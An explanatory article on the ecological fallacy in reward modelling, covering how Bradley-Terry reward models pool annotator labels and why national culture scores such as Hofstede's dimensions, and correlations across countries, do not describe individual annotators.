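# National culture scores and individual annotators: the ecological fallacy in reward modelling

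## What are preference labels and national culture scores, and why would anyone combine them?

A reward model is a program that takes a question and a candidate answer and outputs one number, meant to track how good people would find the answer. AI developers use these numbers, which are based on human choices, to train chatbots. To collect the choices, a developer shows a person, called an annotator, two answers to the same question. The annotator picks the better one, and the developer stores the pick as a preference label. Some datasets contain a related kind of record, the safety rating, in which an annotator judges how harmful or offensive a single item is.

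The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they have the language model write answers, score those answers with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model is wrong about what people prefer, the language model can therefore learn the same error.

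### From choices to a reward

The usual fit relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assigns each answer a reward, r, and makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half.

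*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Answer A offers comfort through the user's faith, and answer B gives secular advice about healing taking time. Suppose the reward model currently scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a predicted probability of 0.73 that an annotator picks A. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. It is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B. Training adjusts the rewards to make the total penalty over many thousands of labels small.

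The code in Lambert's book computes the penalty from the two rewards alone, without any information about the annotator. Now suppose 100 annotators label the pair and 73 pick A, the answer about faith. All 100 might be torn, each picking A roughly three times in four, or 73 might always pick A and 27 never pick it. The best-fitting difference is again about 1 in both cases, and the reward model comes out the same, because the fit treats the whole pool as one somewhat inconsistent annotator. Lambert lists it as an open question whether developers should treat disagreement among annotators as noise or as a signal.

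### Why annotators come from many countries

Chatbots have users all over the world, so a developer who wants to serve them needs labels from more than one place. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, had the polling firm YouGov recruit 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 everyday prompts, participants chose among four answers, three of which the researchers had curated to express different values. Preferences varied widely within all five countries. The researchers also had 21 language models answer the same prompts, and the models' English answers matched only 41 percent of the human preferences. The team then published Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by annotators in the same five countries.

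Such pools are still unusual among published datasets. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) describe most human feedback datasets as geographically homogeneous, with PRISM, a collection of conversations between chatbots and people from many countries, as a notable exception. They searched 1,062 candidate records for safety datasets that reported both the annotators' demographics and some geographic fact about them, such as country of birth or residence, and found eight. Outsiders know less about commercial labels. Lambert describes developers buying them from vendors in weekly batches, and treats who the annotators are as an open question.

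A developer with an international pool may know little about each annotator beyond country, age and gender, and may have only a few of their labels. But published tables give a set of scores on values for nearly every country where the developer is likely to recruit.

### How a country gets a score

The best-known of these tables goes back to Geert Hofstede (1928–2020), a Dutch researcher who worked with surveys of IBM employees from the late 1960s and early 1970s. According to his 2013 note, *Replicating and Extending Cross-National Value Studies*, his 1980 book compared employees in seven occupational categories across 40 of IBM's national subsidiaries, so that nationality varied while the employer and kind of job stayed constant. He used the averaged answers to derive four dimensions on which countries differ, and later work added two more.

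The table below lists the six dimensions, with definitions condensed from Hofstede's note and *Measuring Cultural Dimensions* (Gerlach and Eriksson, 2021). It also gives two countries' scores from *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (2024), which used them as the human reference for language models playing people of nine nationalities.

| Dimension | What a high score stands for | United States | India |
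|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Less powerful people expect and accept that power is unequal | 40 | 77 |
| Individualism | People look after themselves and their immediate family, with loose ties beyond | 91 | 48 |
| Masculinity | Achievement, assertiveness and material success count for more than modesty and quality of life | 62 | 56 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Ambiguous or unknown situations make people uncomfortable | 46 | 40 |
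| Long-term orientation | Society encourages thrift and effort as preparation for the future | 26 | 51 |
| Indulgence | Society leaves people free to follow basic drives and enjoy life | 68 | 26 |

According to the Culture Factor Group's *Frequently asked questions*, the publisher of the scores updated those for individualism and long-term orientation in 2023, based on a replication study in 56 countries. Two papers that report using "Hofstede's scores" may therefore have used different numbers.

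Each number is a national culture score: a value for a country on one dimension, computed from the averaged survey answers of its respondents. The arithmetic is easiest to see in the current version of Hofstede's questionnaire, the Values Survey Module 2013 (VSM 2013), which has four questions for each dimension. For individualism, Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013) has respondents imagine an ideal job and mark how important four things would be to them, from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of very little or no importance). A higher mean therefore stands for less importance. With m for the country's mean answer to an item, the score is

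Individualism = 35 × (m4 − m1) + 35 × (m9 − m6) + C

Here are invented means for two countries.

| Item | Country X | Country Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sufficient time for personal or home life | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 4. Security of employment | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 6. Interesting work | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 9. A job that family and friends respect | 2.6 | 1.8 |

Country X gets 35 × 0.2 + 35 × 0.9 = 38.5, plus C. Country Y gets 35 × (−0.4) + 35 × (−0.1) = −17.5, plus C. The countries are 56 points apart on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 100, but their mean answers differ by no more than 0.8 of a step on any item, and by 0.4 of a step on average. The gap in scores looks large because the formula multiplies by 35. Each respondent has little effect on the score, since in a national sample of 400, one person who moves one answer by one step shifts it by less than a tenth of a point.

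Researchers choose the constant C themselves, usually to bring their results into the range from 0 to 100. Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, point out that nobody has published the constants behind the official country scores. The difference between a newly computed score and an official one therefore can't be determined, and only differences between groups scored in the same way are meaningful. Hofstede also required the samples being compared to match in every measurable respect except nationality.

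The official scores for power distance and individualism come largely from the original IBM questions, not from VSM 2013, whose reliability Gerlach and Eriksson dispute.

### Two other ways to measure values

The World Values Survey polls adults in general, not the staff of one company. Its seventh wave reached 93,728 respondents in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived two axes from the survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (individual autonomy). The Inglehart-Welzel map plots each country on these axes and groups countries that are close together on the map into cultural zones. The zones need not follow geography.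 For example, Saakyan and colleagues note that the "Latin America" zone includes the Philippines.

Shalom Schwartz, an Israeli psychologist, studied basic values such as security, achievement and benevolence, and surveyed school teachers and university students in 38 nations. Each item in his Portrait Values Questionnaire describes a person in a sentence or two, and respondents mark how much that person is like them. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023) adapted this format for language models. A value questionnaire like this one surveys one person's general values, so a developer could in principle give it to every annotator instead of looking up the annotator's country.

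### What a developer might do with a country score

In the example of the user who is struggling with a loss, some of the annotators might live in a country towards the traditional end of the Inglehart-Welzel map. A developer could use that fact in four ways.

1. Guess one annotator's preference. The country leans traditional, so the developer assumes that this annotator would pick the answer about faith.
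2. Fill in missing labels. Annotators from the country have labelled 300 of 1,000 pairs, and the developer derives the other 700 labels from the country's profile and trains the reward model on all of them.
3. Instruct a language model to play an annotator from that country, and store the model's choices as preference labels.
4. Decide where to recruit. The developer sees that the present annotators all come from one corner of the map and pays for labels in countries elsewhere on it.

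People who live in the country choose between the two answers only when the score is used for recruiting. The other three uses base the choice on the score or on a model's representation of the country.

Recent AI research has parallels to most of these. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, observe that work on cultural alignment often uses simulated members, a few experts or a single aggregated profile to represent a whole community. Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, give a clear example of the aggregated profile. They reduced all the respondents' answers to each of 94 World Values Survey questions to one answer (the median, the mean or the most common) and trained language models to predict it. They were studying privacy, and the method is reasonable enough for predicting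 a group's typical answer. But if 60 percent of respondents choose "very often" and 40 percent choose "not at all often", the median is "very often", and the training data omits the minority's answer. A developer who filled gaps in a set of preference labels this way would lose minority preferences too.

In *ACE-Align*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) object to treating a culture as homogeneous and keep more of the variation within it. They trained a model on World Values Survey answers from people in 14 countries, broken down by gender, education, marital status and urban or rural residence, so that it would learn how answers shift when one of these attributes changes. The training targets are still the answers of groups, but the groups are much smaller than a nation.

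Role-play is the most popular approach, though so far researchers have used it mainly to test models and not to produce preference labels. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) put a country's name into the prompt and checked whether four models, including GPT-5.4, moved towards that country's World Values Survey answers on 101 questions. Asseri and Asseri had a model answer the VSM 2013 as 12 Saudi and 12 American personas, then compared the difference between the two groups with the published difference between the countries. Measured along the direction of the published difference, the model's difference was 87 percent as large in English and 62 percent as large in Arabic. On long-term orientation, its Saudi personas scored 33 points below its American ones, whereas Hofstede's Saudi score is 10 points above the American score. The two researchers compared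 only differences because the constants are unknown. Other studies measure distances directly from the official scores. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) adds up a model's distances from the American or Chinese scores on the six dimensions, and *CulFiT* (2025) evaluates newly trained models by their average distance from the scores of nine cultures. Such results depend partly on the value that the researchers chose for C.

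Fewer projects use national culture data to recruit annotators. Of the eight datasets that Saakyan and colleagues examined, one, CulturalFrames, used the World Values Survey to plan where to recruit annotators, and two used Hofstede's dimensions only afterwards, in side analyses. Zhang and colleagues used the Inglehart-Welzel axes to make sure that the available answers expressed different values, then let each participant choose among them.

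Most of these projects aim at a national or group average, which can sensibly be compared with a survey average. A preference label, however, is one person's choice between two particular answers. Hofstede warned against reading his scores as facts about individuals, an error social scientists call the ecological fallacy, and at least the first use on the list looks like a clear case of it. It is less obvious whether a country score supports the other three.

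## What is the ecological fallacy, and how can a pattern among countries vanish among people?

The ecological fallacy is inferring something about individuals from data that describe only groups. A developer commits it by expecting one annotator to pick the answer about faith because the annotator's country leans traditional. The name comes from an old use of "ecological" in statistics for figures that describe an area or other environment where people live. *Fashion founded on a flaw* (McSweeney, 2013) traces the term to Selvin's 1958 critique of Émile Durkheim's research on suicide.

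People commit the ecological fallacy in two ways. They assume that a member of a group matches the group's average, or that a correlation across groups also holds across individuals.

### Giving a member the group's average

If most people like Star Wars, it doesn't follow that Sally does. The error in this example, from *Appendix F* of an online textbook on social research, is easy to spot, but it is easier to miss when the group is a country and the average is a published score. McSweeney's example is inferring that any Japanese person is collectivist because Japan supposedly has a collectivist culture.

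The error in such an inference depends on how much the members of the group differ, which an average doesn't show. Suppose ten annotators rate religious advice on a scale from −5 (strong dislike) to +5 (strong liking). Seven give it −1 and three give it +4. The mean is +0.5, a mild liking. A developer who assumed that each annotator mildly liked religious advice would be wrong about all ten, since seven dislike it and three like it a great deal.

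If 60 percent of a country's adults prefer answer A, it is not a fallacy to say that a randomly drawn adult has a 60 percent chance of preferring it. The developer would still need some reason to think that the annotator resembles a random draw, because people who sign up for labelling work may differ from other adults in their country in age, schooling and much else.

A group can have a property that none of its members has. McSweeney repeats an example that Schwartz, the psychologist behind the Portrait Values Questionnaire, took from Zito. A hung jury is undecided about whether the accused is guilty because its members are very decided and disagree with one another. Similarly, if half of a country's annotators always pick the answer about faith and half never do, their preference labels taken together look indifferent to faith, although no annotator is. Van de Vijver and Poortinga, whom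 McSweeney cites, call it a structure error to use a concept at a level where it doesn't apply. They distinguish this from a level error, which is transferring a score from one level to another.

### Carrying a correlation from groups to persons

*Appendix F* also has a small invented dataset in which a correlation reverses. Seven volunteers at each of three food banks report how many hours a month they volunteer and whether they are generally happy. Downtown, the volunteers average 40 hours and 43 percent are happy. Uptown, they average 10 hours and 71 percent are happy. The third bank is in between on both. Across the three banks, more volunteering goes with less happiness, with a correlation of −0.98. Across the 21 volunteers, the correlation is +0.31, since the happy ones average 28 hours and the others 17. Within each bank, too, the happy volunteers put in more hours than the unhappy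 ones.

The classic demonstration is Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), which used 1930 United States census data on about 97 million people aged ten and over. Robinson correlated illiteracy with race and with foreign birth across persons, across the 48 states, and across the Census Bureau's nine divisions of states. A correlation across group averages or percentages, such as those for states and divisions, is an ecological correlation.

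| Illiteracy correlated with | Persons | States | Divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black (for areas: percentage Black) | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being foreign-born (for areas: percentage foreign-born) | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

Sixteen percent of Black Americans were illiterate, against 3 percent of white Americans. But most people of either race could read, so race was a weak guide to whether a particular person could. The correlation between race and illiteracy is more than four times as strong across divisions as across individuals. For foreign birth, the correlation changes sign. About 10 percent of foreign-born people were illiterate, against 3 percent of the native-born, yet states with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. Both can be true only if immigrants tended to live where the native-born were unusually literate.

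Robinson explains that the two kinds of correlation use different numbers from the same census tables. New England had 76,000 Black residents and 244,000 illiterate residents in a population of 6.7 million. An ecological correlation uses only totals like these. The correlation across people also depends on how many were both Black and illiterate. That number was 4,000, but any number from 0 to 76,000 would have left the totals unchanged.

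Both correlations also grew stronger when Robinson merged the states into divisions, and he argued that this usually happens as areas get larger. Most countries are larger than most of his states, so there is no reason to expect correlations among national culture scores to be closer to the correlations among people than his state correlations were.

### The arithmetic

Robinson gave an exact relation between the two kinds of correlation. Rearranged, and with countries in place of states, it is

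r(total) = ηx·ηy·r(between) + √(1−ηx²)·√(1−ηy²)·r(within)

Here x and y are two traits. The square of ηx (eta) is the between-country share of x, the fraction of its variance among all people that lies between country means, and the square of ηy is the same for y. The ecological correlation across countries is r(between). The correlation among compatriots is r(within), which is positive if people above their country's mean on x also tend to be above its mean on y.

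Suppose x is an annotator's deference to authority, according to a value questionnaire, and y is the annotator's liking for cautious answers, counted as the fraction of preference labels in which the annotator chose the more cautious of the two. Both between-country shares are 0.10. Across countries the correlation is 0.8, so the more deferential countries clearly favour caution. Among compatriots it is −0.1. Then

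r(total) = √0.10·√0.10·0.8 + √0.90·√0.90·(−0.1) = 0.08 − 0.09 = −0.01

Across all the annotators, deference has practically no relation to a preference for cautious answers, and within any one country, the more deferential annotators like caution slightly less than the others do. A developer who looked only at country averages would still conclude that deferential annotators want cautious answers.

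With shares of 0.10, the correlation across countries has a weight of 0.10 and the correlation among compatriots has a weight of 0.90. Even a perfect correlation across countries would therefore add only 0.10 to the total. If the correlation across countries is 0.8, the correlation across persons can be anywhere from −0.82 to 0.98, depending on the correlation among compatriots. For the correlation across persons to be 0.8 too, the correlation among compatriots would have to be 0.8. Robinson accepted that an ecological correlation could in theory equal the one across persons, but thought the necessary conditions were far from those researchers ordinarily meet. The shares of 0.10 are, if anything, too high, since McSweeney quotes Hofstede's own figure that nationality accounts for 4.2 percent of the variance.

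### Why the two correlations come apart

Averaging answers by country removes most of the variation among individuals. For example, a survey might cover 400 people in each country, with a total variance among people of 1, made up of 0.10 between country means and 0.90 within countries. Individual deviations largely cancel in each average, adding only 0.90/400, or about 0.002, to the variance of the country averages. Differences between countries therefore make up 98 percent of the variance among country averages, compared with 10 percent of the variance among people. Any link between deference and caution within a country has almost no influence on the country averages.

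Groups also differ in more ways than the two that a researcher correlates. In *Revisiting Robinson*, Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009) reanalysed the 1930 census using a multilevel model, a regression that here separated variation among people from variation among states. Illiteracy differed widely among states, and their racial and immigrant make-up could not explain the differences. State laws that segregated schools strongly affected illiteracy, especially among Black residents. Part of Robinson's correlation across states therefore probably reflects how the states ran their schools.

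A similar process could explain the invented figures for deference and caution. Suppose the authorities in some countries punish careless talk online. Nearly everyone there might become more deferential and fonder of cautious answers, which would produce a strong correlation across countries. Within each country, however, the most deferential people might like answers that sound like an expert giving instructions, and dislike caveats.

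### What group totals can establish about persons

Group data can rule out some possibilities about individuals. If all the annotators in a country picked answer A, we can infer without further assumptions that each of them did. Even when annotators disagree, the totals limit how individuals could have answered, as Duncan and Davis pointed out in 1953. King (1997), in *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, worked out general formulas for this approach, called the method of bounds.

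Suppose that 75 of 100 annotators are deferential and that 50 of the 100 picked the cautious answer, but the developer has only these totals. At most 50 deferential annotators can have picked the cautious answer. At least 25 must have, because there are only 25 other annotators to account for the rest. The rate among deferential annotators is therefore somewhere between one third and two thirds. In general, if a fraction X of a group has some trait and a fraction T of the group made some choice, the rate of that choice among people with the trait is

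- at least (T − (1 − X)) / X, or 0 if that is negative
- at most T / X, or 1 if that is greater than 1.

The table applies the formulas to this example, to Robinson's census figures for New England, and to a case where nearly everyone agrees.

| Whose rate? | X | T | Possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferential annotators choosing caution | 75% | 50% | 33% to 67% |
| Other annotators choosing caution | 25% | 50% | 0% to 100% |
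| Illiteracy among white New Englanders | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.5% to 3.7% |
| Illiteracy among Black New Englanders | 1.1% | 3.6% | 0% to 100% |
| A 30 percent minority, when 97 percent of the whole group chose A | 30% | 97% | 90% to 100% |

The census recorded true rates for New England of 3.6 percent among white residents and 5.3 percent among Black residents. The bounds are tight for a group that makes up nearly the whole population. For a small minority, they are too wide to be useful unless almost everybody made the same choice. For the 100 annotators, the bounds don't even show which group chose caution more often. The deferential annotators might have chosen caution 67 percent of the time and the others never, or the deferential ones 33 percent of the time and the others always.

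An analyst has to make an assumption to get one figure instead of a range. Ecological regression, which Leo Goodman introduced in 1953, compares several groups and assumes that people with the trait make the choice at the same rate in every group, as do people without it, though the two rates can differ. A weaker version of the assumption lets the rates vary between groups, as long as they don't vary with how common the trait is.

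King has an example about women voters and a referendum that carries over to annotators. In one country, 40 of 100 annotators are deferential and 40 of the 100 prefer caution. In another, both numbers are 60. Taking the two countries together, there are 100 deferential annotators and 100 others. The same totals fit each of these assumptions:

| Assumption | Deferential annotators who prefer caution | Other annotators who prefer caution |
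|---|---|---|
| Each type has the same rate in both countries (ecological regression) | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Deference makes no difference inside a country | 52 of 100 | 48 of 100 |
| As few deferential annotators prefer caution as the totals allow | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

In 1991, Freedman and colleagues criticised ecological regression by assuming that voters of different races in the same neighbourhood vote alike. The equivalent assumption here is that deference makes no difference within a country. King thinks the neighbourhood assumption describes American voters poorly, but he agrees that it leads to the same regression line as Goodman's assumption. An analyst therefore can't use the fitted line to determine which assumption is right.

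The assumption of equal rates can produce impossible estimates. In a federal case about Ohio's electoral districts, heard in 1994, an expert witness used a version of ecological regression to estimate what percentage of Black voters had supported Black Democrats running against white Republicans. King, a consultant to the state, lists 23 of the estimates, of which 13 are above 100 percent, including one of 109.63 percent. Goodman had advised against using his method where its assumptions fail, and they fail whenever people respond to those around them. For example, white voters in a mostly Black precinct may turn out at a different rate from white voters elsewhere. An analyst applying the method to annotators from many countries would have to assume that people who don't defer to authority like caution as much in India as in France.

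King's own method lets the rates differ from place to place and combines a statistical model with the bounds, so it can't produce estimates above 100 percent. He tested it on data with known individual figures and reports that it works well. He also says no method will always be accurate, because the information about individuals is missing.

### When group data are the best evidence

Robinson concluded that ecological correlations can't validly replace correlations across persons. According to King, many social scientists took this as a reason to stop using group data, and whole areas of research declined. He considers this a loss because some questions can be studied only with group data. No surveys recorded who voted for the Nazi party in the early 1930s, but historians have election returns and census figures from some of Germany's 1,200 districts. American courts that apply the Voting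 Rights Act need to establish whether racial groups vote differently, but the secret ballot hides how each person voted. *Assessing and adjusting for bias in ecological analysis using multiple sample datasets* (2025) notes that health researchers, too, often lack data linking each person's exposure to their outcome. King gives the example of household radon and lung cancer, for which a study of individuals would need measurements on tens of thousands of people.

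Other defenders of group data dispute that individual data are always closer to the truth, a belief that *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* (2014) criticises as "individualistic primacy". Subramanian and colleagues' reanalysis of Robinson's census data supports this criticism. When they accounted for differences between states, the individual-level associations of race and foreign birth with illiteracy became considerably weaker. A researcher with individual records but no information on where people lived would have attributed some of the states' effect to race.

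That is a good reason to record an annotator's country alongside their labels, but not to use the country in place of the labels. Group data are enough when the question is about groups, such as how infant mortality differs between nations or which parts of the world a dataset has left out. When the question is about individuals and nobody can observe them, group data are still worth using if the bounds are tight or the analyst has outside evidence for the extra assumptions. Developers can usually observe what an annotator prefers, since they are already paying the annotator to choose between answers.

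## What did Hofstede say his scores measure, and do his dimensions exist in individuals?

Hofstede, who had trained as a psychologist, first analysed more than 100,000 IBM questionnaires person by person. BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture*, an essay he wrote decades later, describes a long struggle that ended when he compared the mean answers of countries instead. The differences then made sense to him as different solutions to problems every society faces, such as how to deal with inequality. His dimensions come from this comparison of countries, and he found no matching set among individuals.

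In *Dimensions do not exist*, Hofstede (2002) recalls writing "CULTURE DOESN'T EXIST" for each new class of students. He regarded culture, values and dimensions as constructs, like forces in physics. Researchers define them and should be prepared to drop them when they no longer help to explain and predict behaviour. The IBM surveys, he wrote, had measured differences between national cultures, so a score compares one society with another.

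### Why the dimensions change with the level

Each of Hofstede's dimensions combines questions whose average answers rise and fall together from country to country. In the OpenMind essay he says that the same questions usually do not correlate across individuals, and may even show the reverse relationship, because people in a society often supplement each other.

Two of the questions behind the individualism score show how that could happen. Respondents rate how important it is to have a secure job and to have a job that their family and friends respect. If unemployment in some countries means ruin and shame for a whole family, most people there will want both things, and most people in safer countries will care less about either, so the two averages will correlate across countries. But within one of those families, a sister might take a dull, secure job so that her brother can try for a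 prestigious one.

In his second large project, Hofstede and his colleagues surveyed 20 units in ten Danish and Dutch organisations and compared the units' average answers. They found six dimensions, such as whether a unit cares more about procedures or results and how tightly it controls its staff. These had little in common with the national dimensions. Michael Bond and Chung-Leung Luk later reanalysed the same answers across individuals, after removing the differences between units. They also found six dimensions, but five of them closely resembled the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The dimensions found in the same answers therefore depended on whether the analysis compared units or individuals.

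The evidence Hofstede offered for his national dimensions is also evidence about countries. By 2001 he had listed more than 400 significant correlations between the scores and other national figures. Countries that score high on uncertainty avoidance tend to have more laws and faster drivers, and countries that score high on indulgence tend to have more obesity. In a joint study with the personality researcher Robert McCrae, individualism accounted for 39 percent of the variance in average extraversion across more than 30 countries (a correlation of about 0.62). This is an ecological correlation, so it does not show that an extraverted annotator is also an individualist.

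Hofstede called it a common error to apply the dimensions to individuals, and he cited Robinson for the term "ecological fallacy". He wrote that individuals have personalities but no personal culture. The culture they grew up in is one of many influences on those personalities. He thought confusing societies with individuals made no sense conceptually or statistically and could lead to stereotyping.

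### Matched samples and the Sharjah students

A comparison between countries can avoid the ecological fallacy and still be unsound. A group's average answers depend on its members' age, schooling and occupation as well as their nationality, which is why Hofstede insisted on matched samples like those from IBM. Between 1971 and 1973 he also gave some of the IBM survey's questions to 362 managers from about 30 countries who were attending a business school in Lausanne. These managers worked for many organisations and all answered in English, yet the major differences between countries appeared again. Neither working for IBM nor the translation of the questions could therefore have produced the whole pattern.

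His 2013 note is about a study that ignored this requirement. Oliver Fischer and Ahmad Al-Issa had translated a 1994 version of his questionnaire, the VSM 94, into Arabic and given it to 329 students from seven Arab societies at the University of Sharjah. When Fischer told him about it in 2006, Hofstede wrote back that he hoped they had matched groups in other countries, but they had none. Their 2012 article, whose title begins "In for a surprise", compared the students' scores with those for IBM's Arabic-speaking region, which came from 141 employees surveyed between 1967 and 1973. The two sets of scores did not agree.

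Hofstede replied that only similar scores would have justified surprise. The two groups differed in age and occupation, the surveys were about 35 years apart, and the two lists of seven countries had only four in common. Any of these differences could have changed the averages, so the gap in scores doesn't show that Arab culture changed or that the original scores were wrong.

He thought the two researchers had missed a better comparison in their own data, between the seven groups of students, who all attended one university and were roughly matched. Syrian students scored highest on power distance and Egyptian students lowest, and Hofstede suggested that such differences were relevant to how the Arab Spring had affected each country. The survey seems weak support for that suggestion. The smallest group had 24 students, whereas the manual for the current questionnaire, the VSM 2013, recommends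 at least 50 respondents per country. Hofstede himself pointed out that nobody had reported the proportion of women in each group, which affects the masculinity score. Young people who study in Sharjah may also differ from those who stay in their home country, in ways that vary by country.

The download page for Geert Hofstede's *VSM 2013* questionnaire links to this note under the heading "Read this before using the VSM". Developers can make the Sharjah mistake with preference labels too. If a developer hires university students in Brazil and full-time labellers in France, a difference between the two sets of labels may have nothing to do with nationality. Matching the two groups would make the comparison of countries fairer, but the comparison still wouldn't describe any individual Brazilian.

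### What happens when researchers score one person on a national dimension?

Paul Brewer and Sunil Venaik, of the University of Queensland, applied Hofstede's warning to the literature that uses his work. In *On the misuse of national culture dimensions* (2012), they concluded that the dimensions "do not exist at the individual level" and advised practitioners not to use the scores in decisions about individuals. They made the same criticism of work based on GLOBE, a project in which Robert House and colleagues surveyed middle managers in 62 societies.

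Brewer and Venaik (2014), in *The Ecological Fallacy in National Culture Research*, point out that the survey questions behind both projects' scales correlate across nations, but not in the same way across individuals or organisations.

This matters because adding up several answers is useful only if the answers tend to correlate. Suppose a developer puts two annotators' answers into the VSM 2013 formula for individualism. The answers run from 1 (most important) to 5 (least important).

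| How important is it? | Annotator P | Annotator Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Time for personal or home life | 1 | 2 |
| 4. Security of employment | 4 | 2 |
| 6. Interesting work | 2 | 1 |
| 9. A job that family and friends respect | 2 | 4 |

P scores 35 × (4 − 1) + 35 × (2 − 2) = 105, plus the constant C. Q scores 35 × (2 − 2) + 35 × (4 − 1) = 105, plus C. Their scores are identical, though P cares about other people's respect and hardly at all about job security, while Q is the other way round. Such pairs would be rare, and the score would be a fair summary of a person, if the four answers were correlated among individuals. Otherwise, a developer who knows only the score knows very little about either annotator. The formula also suits individuals badly because one person's score can fall anywhere from −280 to 280, plus C, whereas the scores of countries span about 100 points.

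Researchers make this mistake even in top journals. Brewer and Venaik analysed five articles in detail from such journals in organisational behaviour, general management, international business, marketing and accounting, and found that all five projected national characteristics onto individuals or organisations. They blame this practice for invalid theories and for stereotypes among practitioners. Hofstede reported in his OpenMind essay that, of 180 studies in a 2006 review of research using his framework, 100 had applied the national dimensions to individuals.

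Brewer and Venaik also partly blame Hofstede and GLOBE, accusing both of committing the error in their own definitions and discussions. Hofstede's texts offer some support for this. He wrote with Michael Minkov that the dimensions are "meaningless as descriptors of individuals", a phrase McSweeney repeats from Brewer and Venaik. Yet he defined uncertainty avoidance by how threatened the members of a culture feel, which sounds like a description of people. In the OpenMind essay, a few pages before the warning about individuals, he calls gender and nationality "most decisive for our basic values". A developer who read only that phrase could reasonably think that nationality was the best available guide to an annotator's values.

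### Does national culture determine what people do?

McSweeney also objects that many users of national culture scores assume not only that individuals resemble their country, but that national culture causes their behaviour. He calls this the "ecological mono-deterministic fallacy", because these users treat national culture as the only cause.

One of his examples, taken from Breidenbach and Nyíri, is about the carmaker DaimlerChrysler. Its chairman decided not to appoint a Japanese manager to run a plant in India because he was convinced that "Shinto culture" and "Hindu culture" did not go together. Most of the workers at the plant were Muslims. The chairman had inferred the cultures of the candidate and the workers from the candidate's nationality and the plant's location.

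McSweeney argues that Hofstede's and GLOBE's questionnaires could not show that culture causes behaviour, because they contain no observations of behaviour. He also argues that behaviour varies a great deal within countries. Homicide rates, for instance, differ immensely between places, classes and ethnic groups in the same nation. He accepts that some behaviour is nearly uniform, such as driving on the right in Germany, but a traffic law explains that without appeal to shared values.

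Hofstede rejected an earlier version of this charge in a 2002 reply. He said he had never claimed that culture was the only thing worth attention, and that economic, political or institutional factors often explain a case better. He added that the correlations between his scores and other national figures did not imply a direction of causation.

So Hofstede and McSweeney disagree less about determinism than the tone of their exchange suggests. McSweeney is right that national culture does not determine what each person does, since people within a country vary. But growing up in a country could still make some preferences more likely. That influence might be strong or absent when a particular annotator compares a particular pair of answers, and we cannot tell which from a national culture score.

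### A test with Schwartz's values

Brewer and Venaik's criticism applies to Hofstede's and GLOBE's scales, but the values in another questionnaire might group together in much the same way among countries and among individuals. Ronald Fischer, Vauclair and colleagues, including Schwartz, tested this for the Schwartz Value Survey in *Are individual-level and country-level value structures different?* (2010), using data from 53 and 66 countries. Ronald Fischer is not the Oliver Fischer of the Sharjah study.

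They used multidimensional scaling, which turns correlations into a map. Each value is a point, and values that tend to go together lie close to each other. Individual data give one map, and country averages give another. The researchers then used generalised Procrustes analysis, which rotates and rescales the maps to align them as closely as possible, and measured how well they fitted. Isomorphism means that the match is good enough to treat the two structures as the same.

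The maps were substantially similar, but the measures of fit fell somewhat short of isomorphism, partly because individual items had shifted position between the maps and partly because the sample of countries was small. A survey may have tens of thousands of respondents, but the country-level map uses only one average per country. With 53 countries, two unrelated values can easily show a correlation of 0.2 or −0.2 by chance, which is enough to move points on the map. The true structures may therefore be more similar than the measured ones.

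This result weakens the claim that values at the two levels are entirely different, at least for Schwartz's questionnaire. If security and conformity lie close together on both maps, a researcher has some reason to use the same words for a country and for a person. A developer who gave annotators the questionnaire would also have some reason to combine each annotator's answers under headings like those used for countries, after checking the items whose positions differ between the maps.

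But a matching structure does not justify applying a country's score to a person. Suppose security and conformity correlate at 0.6 both across countries and among compatriots, a perfect match for this pair. If an annotator rates security 1.5 standard deviations below the national average, the best guess is that they rate conformity about 0.9 standard deviations below it (0.6 × 1.5). The developer can make that guess only because the annotator answered the question about security. From the country's average alone, the developer would have guessed that the annotator had a typical attitude to both values, which is wrong for this annotator. In Van de Vijver and Poortinga's terms, a good match reduces the risk of a structure error but not the risk of a level error.

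### Is the current questionnaire sound for countries?

Researchers have disputed whether scores from Hofstede's newer questionnaires describe countries well since Spector, Cooper and Sparks tested one of them, the VSM 94, in *An International Study of the Psychometric Properties of the Hofstede Values Survey* (2001). They found that most of its scales had poor internal consistency, meaning that answers to questions meant to measure the same thing were only weakly correlated. They also repeated Hofstede's analysis of country averages and could not recover his five dimensions.

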